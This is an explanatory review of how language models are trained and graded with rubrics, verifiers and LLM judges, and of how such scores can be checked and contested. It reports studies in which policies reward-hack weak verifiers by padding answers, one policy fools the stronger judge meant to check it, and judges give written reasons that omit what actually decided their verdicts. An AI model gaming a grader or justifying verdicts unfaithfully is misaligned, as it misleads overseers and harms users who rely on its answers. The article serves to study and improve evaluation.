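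When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The verifier in the top row caused a loss in all ten repeat runs, but it was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller loss, but none accounted for it. The good result for the LLM judge comes from one run, with a judge that had made few ranking errors in the earlier check. That result supports testing a judge's rankings before training but doesn't show that judges are safe in general.

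### When the verifier misapplies the rubric

Open-ended tasks rarely allow an exact check, so developers often train with a rubric and an LLM judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this can go wrong. The judge may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something that matters.

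They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The verifier was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

Before training, the weak verifier wrongly credited 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science, judged against the panel's majority. The strong verifier wrongly credited about 5% in each.

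During training, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria the verifier had just begun to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, and gave heavier criteria more weight in the total. These were the shares of new credits that were wrong:

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong verifier | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

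The verifier's mistakes can make up a rising share of new credits without hacking, because a policy with little left to learn makes fewer real gains. But the weakly supervised medical model also got worse. The panel's score for it peaked around step 250 and then declined, while the weak verifier's score kept rising. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. That is a loss of about a fifth of the gain, though the paper reports a quarter. The model trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316.

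The problem also occurred with larger policies. When 14B and 32B models were trained with the weak verifier, the share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier credited something the response only implied or left unsupported. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help with either verifier.

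They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as the policy learned to do what the rubric required without being shown it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak verifier's scores gave no sign that training should stop. Because the method relies on the rubric, it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

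### When the rubric leaves something out

The panel of three judges also compared the strongly supervised medical model's answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

The judges without the rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Only completeness improved, by 1.1 points. Factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. The overall rating fell by 1.0, about half as much as with the weak verifier, so the strong verifier reduced the problem but did not solve it.

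Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happens because the rubrics mostly reward mentioning things. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90% of the weight went to content or features that should be present, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." Only 9% went to avoiding faults, including less than 4% for checking that the content was true. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is much harder than listing what a good one should contain.

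A policy can gain points by adding material. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of criteria for avoiding faults that they met fell from 52% to 50%.

For a given prompt, answers that met more of the presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims. The proportion of false claims did not rise, so the extra errors seem to come from answers making more claims overall. A patient who reads such an answer still sees more false statements. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model with rebalanced rubrics, which would test the explanation directly.

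### Should rubric-free judges have the last word?

The case against the trained model relies heavily on the judges without the rubric, but they also had instructions. Their prompt listed five qualities to rate, including conciseness and relevance. They also had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they amount to a short rubric that penalises the kind of answer training had produced. Part of the 78.4% may come from this wording.

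The result was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The judges without a rubric preferred the original model in 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner under both methods. The trained model also scored higher than the original on HealthBench's own rubrics. But those rubrics put about three quarters of their weight on presence criteria, so they could have the same weakness.

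Using three judges from different companies and showing them the answers in both orders removes some biases, but not the errors that the judges share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the verdicts of nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. They also describe a policy trained against reasoning judges that then fooled the stronger judge meant to check the result. Its creative writing won 89.6% of comparisons on a public benchmark, so even a high score from an outside judge doesn't prove quality.

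The panel is an imperfect reference even when it applies a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using an accuracy measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, and the strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1. If the two are about equally accurate, some of the strong verifier's credits that were counted as wrong may be the panel's mistakes. The weak verifier scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, which supports the contrast between the two verifiers.

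Rubric-free judges are more useful for flagging possible problems than for deciding which answers are better. When the same models reverse their preference once the rubric is removed, somebody should read the answers. The direct test would be for physicians to compare the original and trained models' answers without knowing which was which. Mahmoud and colleagues did not do this, and they trained only one model for each combination of settings.

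### Changing the rubric to make it harder to exploit

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe exploitation of a rubric as overfitting to one fixed version of the criteria. That suggests changing the criteria during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, do this by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable.

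An invented example shows why this might help. One response leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 5 points on average, but the first response's lead is either 10 or 0, while the second's is nearly always between 2 and 8. A trick that satisfies one heavy criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than a generally better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and don't claim to have shown that the method works this way.

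They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them on separate benchmarks. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model:

| | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
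| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The best scores with and without dropout were much closer together than the late averages. A team that can run a stronger judge at regular intervals could therefore get most of dropout's benefit by keeping the best checkpoint. Dropout is more useful when the team can't tell when the score peaked.

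Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped in only a quarter of the steps. Dropping similar criteria together raised the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

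Nearly all of these results come from single training runs with one family of models. The stronger judge also graded with rubrics, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that rubrics tend to omit, and dropout can't add a penalty for false claims to a rubric that lacks one.

Repairing a rubric before training can make it harder to exploit. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France will pass one that also places Paris in Asia. The revised rubric checks the location too. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. But the main experiments used the same language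 model for every agent, so a fault that this model doesn't detect could survive every round of repair.

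## Can someone else check or contest a score?

An outsider can check an exact-match score by running the same program on the same outputs. A score from an LLM judge is harder to check because the judge may give different verdicts when run again, so the evaluator has to keep the original verdicts. The judge's written reasons can't replace those verdicts because they often omit factors that affected them.

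People can also contest a score by contesting the answer key. In one study, experts reviewed models' evidence against their labels for a set of test claims, and this raised the labels' accuracy from 61% to 91%. But once a key changes, new scores can't be compared with old ones.

### What an outsider needs

| Arrangement | What the evaluator should keep, besides the outputs | What a rerun shows |
|---|---|---|
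| Exact match | The dated answer key, the version of each question, the matching program | The same score |
| Executable tests | The tests and the versions of all the software they use | Nearly always the same score |
| Reference or rubric plus judge | The reference or rubric, the judge's exact version, provider, prompt and settings, each raw verdict | A similar score, with some different verdicts |
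| Human judgement | The instructions, each grader's separate verdicts and reasons | Whether other people agree |

The raw verdict is what the judge returned before a program converted it into points. It matters because a rerun can't recover it. In Yorke's test, the same judge changed its verdict on about a fifth of the prompts between runs.

If graders may overrule the source, the record should also show the score the answer would have received under the source and the evidence for departing from it. For example, if a grader accepts "India" when the stored answer is "China", the record should include the stored answer, the date it was written, and the population estimate the grader relied on. Readers can then calculate the total with and without the overrides. They can also check each override, which would expose a grader whose total is right only because its errors cancel out.

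Official guidance covers most of this list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft practices for automated evaluations in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, as it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, builds on that draft in its *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends keeping full logs of both the judge and the model tested, and recording the model version, the provider, the exact code version, the prompts and the scoring settings. It also recommends comparing the judge with human graders on a representative sample.

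*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and science (ISED), recommends disclosing the judge's prompt and version, or the instructions given to human graders. It also recommends stating whether any correct answers change over time, such as the name of Canada's prime minister. Neither document specifically recommends recording overrides. A full judge log would include them only if the judge had to flag departures from the reference.

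Publishing everything means later models may train on the answers. ISED suggests keeping part of a test set private and sharing sensitive material only with trusted bodies, such as government institutes. The public then has to rely on those bodies to check the scores.

Even a published key can be impossible to contest if nobody knows how its author chose the answers. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) describes this problem in a financial reasoning contest. For some questions, the source data contain several valid figures for the requested item and period, and the question doesn't say which to use, but the key accepts only one. The paper looks for a rule behind that choice, such as the figure's position in the document, but finds none in the published materials. Anyone with the key can repeat the scoring, but a contestant who chose another valid figure has no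 rule to cite when contesting the score.

### Do written reasons explain the verdict?

A log of verdicts shows what a judge decided, and the judge's written reasons are supposed to show why. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons do so. They gave six LLM judges 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. Each pair had made-up labels, such as a date of 1950 on one answer and 2025 on the other. They then swapped the labels and left the answers unchanged.

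On the explanations, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labeled 2025. The labels must therefore have determined the choice in at least 30 of the 100 pairs. An accurate account of those choices would have mentioned the date at least that often, but GPT-4o never mentioned it. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on the creative texts shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either.

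Two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, mentioned the date more often, in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On the creative texts, Gemma 3 never mentioned the date, and its choices still shifted by 31 points.

These older models wrote only a brief justification with each verdict, and a judge that reasons at length before deciding might reveal more. Still, an auditor who read only the justifications would have missed most of the labels' influence. *The Silent Judge* (2025) used the same measures and found that the justifications never mentioned the labels.

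A judge's mention of citations doesn't prove that they influenced its verdict. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that preferred an answer with citations described it as better supported or easier to verify, but judges also sometimes mentioned the citations when they declared a tie. Searching the reasons for words like "source" would therefore flag some verdicts that the citations didn't decide.

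A better test is to change the suspected influence and see whether the verdict changes. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with summaries written by LLMs and by older software. The judge saw each pair without labels, with true labels, with false labels, with an impressive but meaningless badge, and with false labels followed by the true ones. The researchers also compared the judge's reasons when its verdict stayed the same. If the texts and the verdict are unchanged but the reasons shift to fit a false label, the reasons are based partly on the label.

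Tapwal and colleagues found that this happened to a substantial degree, and that a three-step procedure markedly reduced it. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source, and can't edit the notes afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and finally adds up the scores to rank the summaries. The procedure also gives an auditor specific passages to check, but a judge can still cite only the passages that favour one side, so the auditor has to read the rest of the source too.

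Sometimes the reasons are accurate but have little effect on the score. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had three Claude models review 60 recent research papers. When five numbers in a paper's text contradicted the rest of it, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers. Yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. The new Mistral judge had a similar fault, giving specific comments but nearly identical scores. In such cases, the comments are more useful than the score.

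The question a judge is asked also affects whether its answer helps anyone contest a decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three LLM judges rate explanations of why someone's request had been denied. An exact check determined whether each explanation was useful, meaning that changing the facts it named would have got the request approved. The table shows how often a useful explanation outscored a useless one, with ties counted as half.

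| Judge | Asked whether the reasons were true | Asked whether changing the named facts would reverse the denial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 62% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 56% | 67% |

Some of this contrast is expected, because these requests had been denied for several reasons and an explanation that named only one could be true but useless. But the judges also rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for truth, and those ratings were barely related to how faithful the explanations were to the actual decisions.

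A score is easier to contest when the grader states what would have changed it. "Lacks detail" is hard to contest, but if the grader says an answer "would have passed if it had stated the dose", anyone with access to the judge can test that by adding the dose and grading the answer again.

### Recomputing a number instead of reading about it

People can check a result without relying on anyone's explanation if a program can recompute it. Nguyen and Bagci built such a check for AI agents that write research papers. For each number in the paper, the agent supplies a short program that calculates it from the raw data. The check reruns the program and compares its output with the printed number. If the printed number is 84.8% and the program returns 81.8421, the number fails. The program must read unaltered data files and can't simply contain the printed number.

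To test the check, the researchers randomly sampled 300 numbers that agents had added or changed. People recomputed 122 of these by hand, including every number the check had flagged, and found 16 errors. The alternative was an auditing agent, which read the finished paper and tried to recompute its numbers without the writer's programs.

| Checker | Errors caught, of 16 | Correct numbers flagged |
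|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the writer's programs | 14 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 auditor, set to flag about as readily | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 auditor, flagging numbers it thought at least 50% likely to be wrong | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 auditor, asked only to flag errors | 4 | 0 |
| Rerunning, or the more sensitive Opus auditor | 16 | 31 |

With only 16 errors, catching 14 rather than 12 doesn't show that rerunning is better than a strong auditor. Rerunning also flagged about twice as many correct numbers as wrong ones, and somebody has to look into each of them. Its advantage is that anyone can repeat the check, get the same result and see the value the program produced.

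Rerunning the writer's programs missed two errors, both because the program calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one case, the program counted 14 data series, but the sentence was about distinct series, and there were only 12 because two were variants of others. A rerun can confirm that a number follows from its program, but a reader still has to judge whether the program measures the right thing. Similarly, anyone can recalculate a benchmark's average score from stored verdicts, but this doesn't show whether the answer key was right.

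A check also has to be routine. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised papers that each contained up to six planted errors. When it could choose whether to run the check, an average of 3.0 errors remained, about the same as the 3.1 with no check. None remained when the check ran automatically after every edit.

### When the named source is late, revised or silent

Forecasting questions are the clearest case of naming a source beforehand, because nobody knows the answer when the question is written. The writer specifies an event, a deadline and which sources count. After the deadline, someone resolves the question as yes or no, or annuls it if neither answer is justified.

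*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) compared an automated system's resolutions with careful human ones and found four errors. The system gave the wrong answer to two questions and resolved two others that it should have annulled. The paper attributes the errors to Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to avoid annulling questions. The model tended to accept text from search results without checking whether the question allowed that source.

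Three questions had sources that could not supply an answer. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the required data. A human could sort out such problems, but resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI.

*CruxBench* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, instructs its resolver to be stricter. The evidence must be explicit and match the criteria, and the event must fall between the stated dates. The resolver leaves the question unresolved if data are missing, the criteria are unclear, or the evidence conflicts.

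A strict rule that drops questions when their source isn't published avoids wrong answers but can bias which questions remain. A shutdown that stops an agency from publishing is an unusual event, and if the benchmark drops every question the shutdown affects, a forecaster who predicted the disruption gets no credit.

Question writers should plan for cases where the source doesn't publish the needed figure, because people could then dispute the score. Suppose the question is "Will the statistics agency report unemployment above 4.5% for October by 30 November?" A shutdown prevents the October survey, while private estimates put unemployment at 4.7%.

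One side argues for "no" because the agency reported no such figure by the deadline. This follows the exact wording, which everyone could read before making a forecast. The other side argues for "yes" because the question was plainly about unemployment, and the best available evidence puts it above 4.5%. On a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, each side would also have money at stake.

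The case for "no" is stronger. Accepting the private estimate would mean choosing a new source after seeing its figure, which naming the agency was meant to prevent. But "no" would reward forecasters for something unrelated to unemployment, so annulling the question would be better for a benchmark meant to measure economic forecasting.

The author could have settled this in advance with a few sentences. The rules could allow an extra month for a late figure, count the first published figure even if the agency later revises it, and annul the question if no figure appears. They could also cover an absurd figure, such as 47% instead of 4.7%. A sensible rule would be to wait a week for the agency to correct it and otherwise annul the question. The resolver would then not need to decide which figures look absurd enough to ignore, except in extreme cases the rule defines.

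### A fixed encyclopedia or a live search?

Methods for checking facts in long texts also differ in their sources. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits a generated biography into single facts and checks each against a fixed copy of Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, also splits a text into facts but runs Google searches and checks each fact against the short extracts they return.

A fixed copy of the sources lets others repeat the check with the same evidence, but it goes out of date and can't confirm facts it doesn't contain. A live search covers far more, but someone who repeats it a month later may see different pages. An evaluator can get much of the benefit of both by searching live and saving the retrieved pages with their dates. An outsider can then check the verdict against the evidence the grader saw, and run a new search to see whether that evidence was incomplete.

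More recent methods read whole documents. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied long AI-written research reports, where one sentence may combine findings from several papers. SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims in their test set correctly. It recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims, because methods that rely on short extracts often call a claim unsupported when no extract states it directly. Their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, searches for relevant documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about the details. With the same underlying model as SAFE, GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of the claims correctly, for $1.16 per claim.

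The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval, because experts had already revised the answer key in response to its objections but not to any from SAFE. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since DeepFact-Eval also agreed with 84.6% and 82.0% of the labels in two outside datasets whose keys it had not influenced.

### Letting a model challenge the key

Huang and colleagues use a procedure called audit-then-score to revise a key. Experts first label a set of claims and write a rationale for each label. A model then checks the same claims. Where its verdict differs from a label, it submits the verdict with evidence. An auditor compares that evidence with the existing rationale and changes the label if the model's case is stronger. The model receives a score only after this audit, based on the revised key.

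The researchers tested this with PhD-level specialists, who checked claims from reports in their own fields. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, mostly sentences in which the researchers had planted an error. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. After auditing three increasingly strong AI agents in turn, they reached 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

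The experts scored 60.8% on the hidden tests, but an ordinary expert key would probably have fewer than 39% of its labels wrong, because 120 of the 143 tests contained planted errors. If the experts got the other 23 right, they caught about 64 of the 120 and missed 47%. By the final labels, 27% of the claims outside the hidden tests were unsupported. If experts missed those at the same rate, about 13% of their ordinary labels would have been wrong, which is still high for a key meant to be final.

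Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about the work, suggests why auditing is easier than labelling. An expert who starts from nothing has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two specific cases. The experts may also have done better because they were looking a second time. A comparison group that rechecked its labels without seeing the agents' evidence would show how much the second look helped.

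The main risk is that experts defer to the model. The results for the first agent, converted here from percentages to numbers of claims, suggest that the experts mostly did not.

| Expert at first | Agent | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
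| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

Experts accepted the agent's verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where the agent was right and they were wrong, but in only 4 of the 23 cases where the agent was wrong and they were right. They achieved 80% accuracy, compared with the 73% they would have achieved by accepting the agent's verdict every time.

The model and the key were both wrong on 16 claims. These were a bigger problem than deference, accounting for more than half of the errors left after this round. Auditors see a claim only if the model's answer differs from the key, so a shared error goes unnoticed until another model gives a different answer. Auditing a random sample of the claims where the model and key agree would catch some of these errors.

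Experts may also defer more to the agents as the agents improve. After seeing an agent win most disputes, they may stop reading its evidence closely, and accuracy could still rise for a while because the agent is usually right. One safeguard would be to include some challenges with evidence known to be bad and measure how often the experts accept them.

That test matters even more when the auditor is an LLM. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on wrong answers, with and without explanations. A plausible explanation made the judges about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer, and deliberately persuasive wording had no greater effect. When a plausible explanation was added to answers the judges had called "definitely incorrect", they accepted 36% to 39% of them, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty.

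Huang and colleagues got better results with AI auditors. In every pairing they tried, the auditor's labels were more accurate than those of the agent it was auditing. Their auditors compared two competing verdicts, which may protect against a one-sided argument. The benchmark's maintainers plan to rely mainly on AI auditors for future updates, with periodic expert checks. They will have experts review the key again once updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts, because repeated revisions could fit the key to the models' tendencies.

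Auditing took much less work than writing the key. The benchmark required more than 400 hours of expert work, and about two thirds of the effort on the test set went into the first labels. A team with less money could audit just some of the disputes. When the researchers simulated auditing a random half of them, accuracy still reached 85.3% after three rounds. Requiring both a human and an AI auditor to approve each change raised accuracy slightly in the second round and lowered it slightly in the third.

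### Why a revised key needs a version number

A revised key can make a new model look better than an old one purely because the two were scored with different versions. Suppose model A scored 85.0% on a 1,000-question benchmark under version 1 of the key, and the newer model B scores 83.0% under the same version. B's developers then challenge the key, and the auditors accept 30 changes, which raises B's score to 86.0% under version 2.

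A's published score is now a point below B's. But suppose that on the 30 changed questions, A had given the new answer 20 times, the old answer 8 times and some other answer twice. Under version 2, A gains 20 correct answers and loses 8, so it scores 86.2% and is still ahead of B.

Each accepted change turns one of B's failures into a pass, so B's challenges could never have lowered its own score, though they can raise or lower other models' scores. The changes may all be correct, but the errors left in the key will tend to be ones B also makes. Fairness therefore requires regrading the earlier models under the new key, and preferably letting them challenge it too.

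The same one-sidedness affects claims about how good a verifier is. Huang and colleagues reviewed the cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels in one outside dataset, SciFact, and raised the verifier's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. Some of those labels may well have been wrong, but reviewing only the disagreements can't uncover cases where the verifier and the label were both wrong, so 94.7% is probably too high.

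Regrading takes little work if the evaluator kept the old outputs and only the key has changed. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), which audits tests of how well models apply written policies, explains that evaluators can apply a corrected answer or scoring program to stored responses if the question, the policy and the case are unchanged. In one benchmark, the correction was to give missing answers a score of zero.

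If a correction changes what the models see, such as when designers restore a rule they had left out of the policy text, the models have to answer again. In one airline task, the rules for allocating baggage allowed more than one answer, and adding an instruction to minimise the cost would settle which was right. But that would create a new task, and an old response may have been a good answer to the original one.

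Comparing scores from an LLM judge also requires using the same judge throughout, because switching judges can change the scores even when the outputs stay the same. If the provider has withdrawn the old judge, the evaluator has to regrade every model's outputs with the new one.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three-part version numbers, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes with a major redesign, the second with an addition or adjustment, and the third with a bug fix. Correcting a reference answer looks like a bug fix, but a few such corrections can reorder a leaderboard when the top models are close together. Each published score should therefore include the full version number.

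The list of changes should give the old answer, the new answer and the evidence for each revision. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* also records which part of the benchmark changed and which version of the source it came from. The old answer key should remain available, because nobody can check the scores published under it without it.

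## How can one protocol use both?

A protocol can use a fixed source to check the facts it covers and let graders decide the rest, with experts checking how often the graders are wrong. Experts can read only a fraction of the outputs, and disagreement among LLM judges is a good guide to which ones to pick. But judges also make the same mistakes as each other, so experts need to check some unanimous verdicts too.

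An invented medical test has 2,000 questions from patients about their medicines. Each answer gets three marks, for dose, completeness and tone. One patient has a cold and asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The test's formulary, a reference book of medicines and doses, gives a maximum of 4 g in 24 hours. A complete answer would also warn that many cold remedies contain paracetamol.

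### Four ways to combine them

| Arrangement | What graders may do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The source decides | Flag a suspected error, but not change the score | Known errors affect scores until auditors correct the source |
| The source decides clear cases | Decide the remaining cases | Expert time, and unnoticed errors among the "clear" cases |
| Graders decide, and experts check a sample | Score every output | New expert labels whenever the judge or the outputs change |
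| The reference is one example of a good answer | Accept good answers that differ from it | Judges may reward resemblance to the example |

The strictest arrangement suits the dose. A grader who thinks the formulary is wrong can flag the entry, but the answer keeps its score until auditors have reviewed the answer key. Until then, the same rule applies to every system, even if the rule is mistaken.

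A strict source needs written rules about which answers count as the same, so that "eight 500 mg tablets" matches "4 g". Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, wrote such rules for citations in a test of 3,772 questions from eight drug databases. An answer gets credit if it cites the right source under another name or cites the original records behind a secondary database. When the database has no data on a question, only an answer that cites nothing gets credit.

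Sending only the doubtful cases to a person saves expert time, but the team has to define "doubtful". Hybrid verifiers in training work similarly, with a second model in place of the person. One simple rule is to accept an LLM judge's verdict if the judge's confidence is at least as high as the level of agreement with people that the team wants, but this rule can miss that level. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested it with GPT-4 and a target of 85%. On two of four datasets, the accepted verdicts did not reach 85% agreement in any run.

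Setting the threshold using human-labelled outputs is safer. Even then, the method can fail when a judge must pick the best of several answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that with more candidates, higher confidence no longer reliably meant more agreement with people, and that splitting the choice into stages restored the relationship.

Passing only doubtful cases to another LLM mostly saves money. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a test in which JEV, a model that returns only a decision, decided the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to another LLM. The combination was cheaper than the best single judge but barely more accurate.

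When scoring completeness, the stored answer works better as an example, because a physician who wrote about cold remedies may have left out other useful advice. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) used this approach for open-ended questions that could have several correct answers. Its LLM judge agreed with medical experts at a kappa of 0.649. The experts focused on clinically relevant errors, while LLM judges relied more on overlap with the reference and often missed contextual errors.

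*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) ties the judge more closely to the physician's answer. Full marks require the same core explanation, next steps, warnings and level of urgency. An answer with a factual error that could harm the patient scores zero, whatever else it gets right. But as the paper describes the scale, an answer with a harmless factual error doesn't qualify for full marks, half marks or zero, so the grader still has to decide how to score it.

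### Which answers should an expert read?

When several judges disagree about an answer, either some of them are wrong or the instructions are unclear. An expert can help in both cases.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on tutoring transcripts. Two experts had spent six months developing a codebook of label definitions and rules for applying them. The researchers had six LLMs label 6,595 utterances using the earliest version of this codebook. Experts then labelled some of the cases on which the models disagreed most and explained their reasons, and an LLM revised the codebook accordingly.

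With the revised codebook, LLMs matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the original codebook, which had taken six months. The revision took only a few extra hours of expert time. When experts answered general questions about the disagreements without seeing the cases, the best result was 60.5%. Two automatic methods without expert labels did worse than the original codebook, so the gain didn't come simply from having an LLM rewrite the instructions. Labelling randomly chosen cases in the same way would show how much of the gain came from the choice of cases.

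The closest evidence to the medical test comes from Cecil and Freedman's *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026). They divided chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections into short sections. GPT-5 and annotators with and without medical training marked the sections they judged to contain factual errors. The researchers then sent 834 sections for review, nearly all because the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Medical experts found errors in 84% of these sections, and a separate group of fact-checkers found errors in 75%.

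According to the medical experts' verdicts, an individual annotator had caught 21% of the errors and GPT-5 had caught 71%. About 90% of GPT-5's warnings were correct. If the researchers had instead used as their answer key only the sections where the annotators agreed, just 2% of its warnings would have counted as correct. A team without expert review might have dismissed GPT-5 as a source of false alarms.

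The reviewers saw the annotators' and GPT-5's comments before giving their final verdict, which may have swayed some of them. However, the medical experts had already reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgements, which they made before reading any comments. Reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed only 67% of the time. The reviewers didn't check roughly 900 sections that nobody had flagged, so the annotators and GPT-5 probably missed more errors than these figures show.

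Collecting more labels doesn't help when physicians themselves are split over whether an answer is complete, because another opinion won't produce a right answer. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates this kind of disagreement from the LLM judge's uncertainty about what experts would say. Lail tested the method on sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, where the judge had to predict what share of people would choose each label.

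Lail obtained extra labels for a tenth of the pairs and compared three ways of choosing those pairs. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertainty due to the judge's lack of knowledge reduced prediction error by 15.0 units, while choosing those with the most total uncertainty reduced it by 8.2. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels was simpler than the first method and worked about as well, reducing error by 14.3 units.

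The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. In another test, it had to predict the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the descriptions gave no information, but 15 when they were detailed and the judge's predictions were nearly perfect.

For the medical test, two physicians could separately read each disputed answer. If they agree, their verdict replaces the judge's. If they don't, the team should record the disagreement and consider whether the instructions need another rule.

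Conflicts between criteria are another reason to involve a person. When permitted weightings of the criteria give different winners, an expert has to make the trade-off, and the team can record the decision as a rule for later cases. The expert can only do this if each criterion has its own score. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared how well chatbot answers covered the claims physicians considered essential with how risky the answers were. The rank correlation was −0.07 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.05), so a complete answer could easily be risky, and a single combined score would hide that.

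### What unanimous judges can hide

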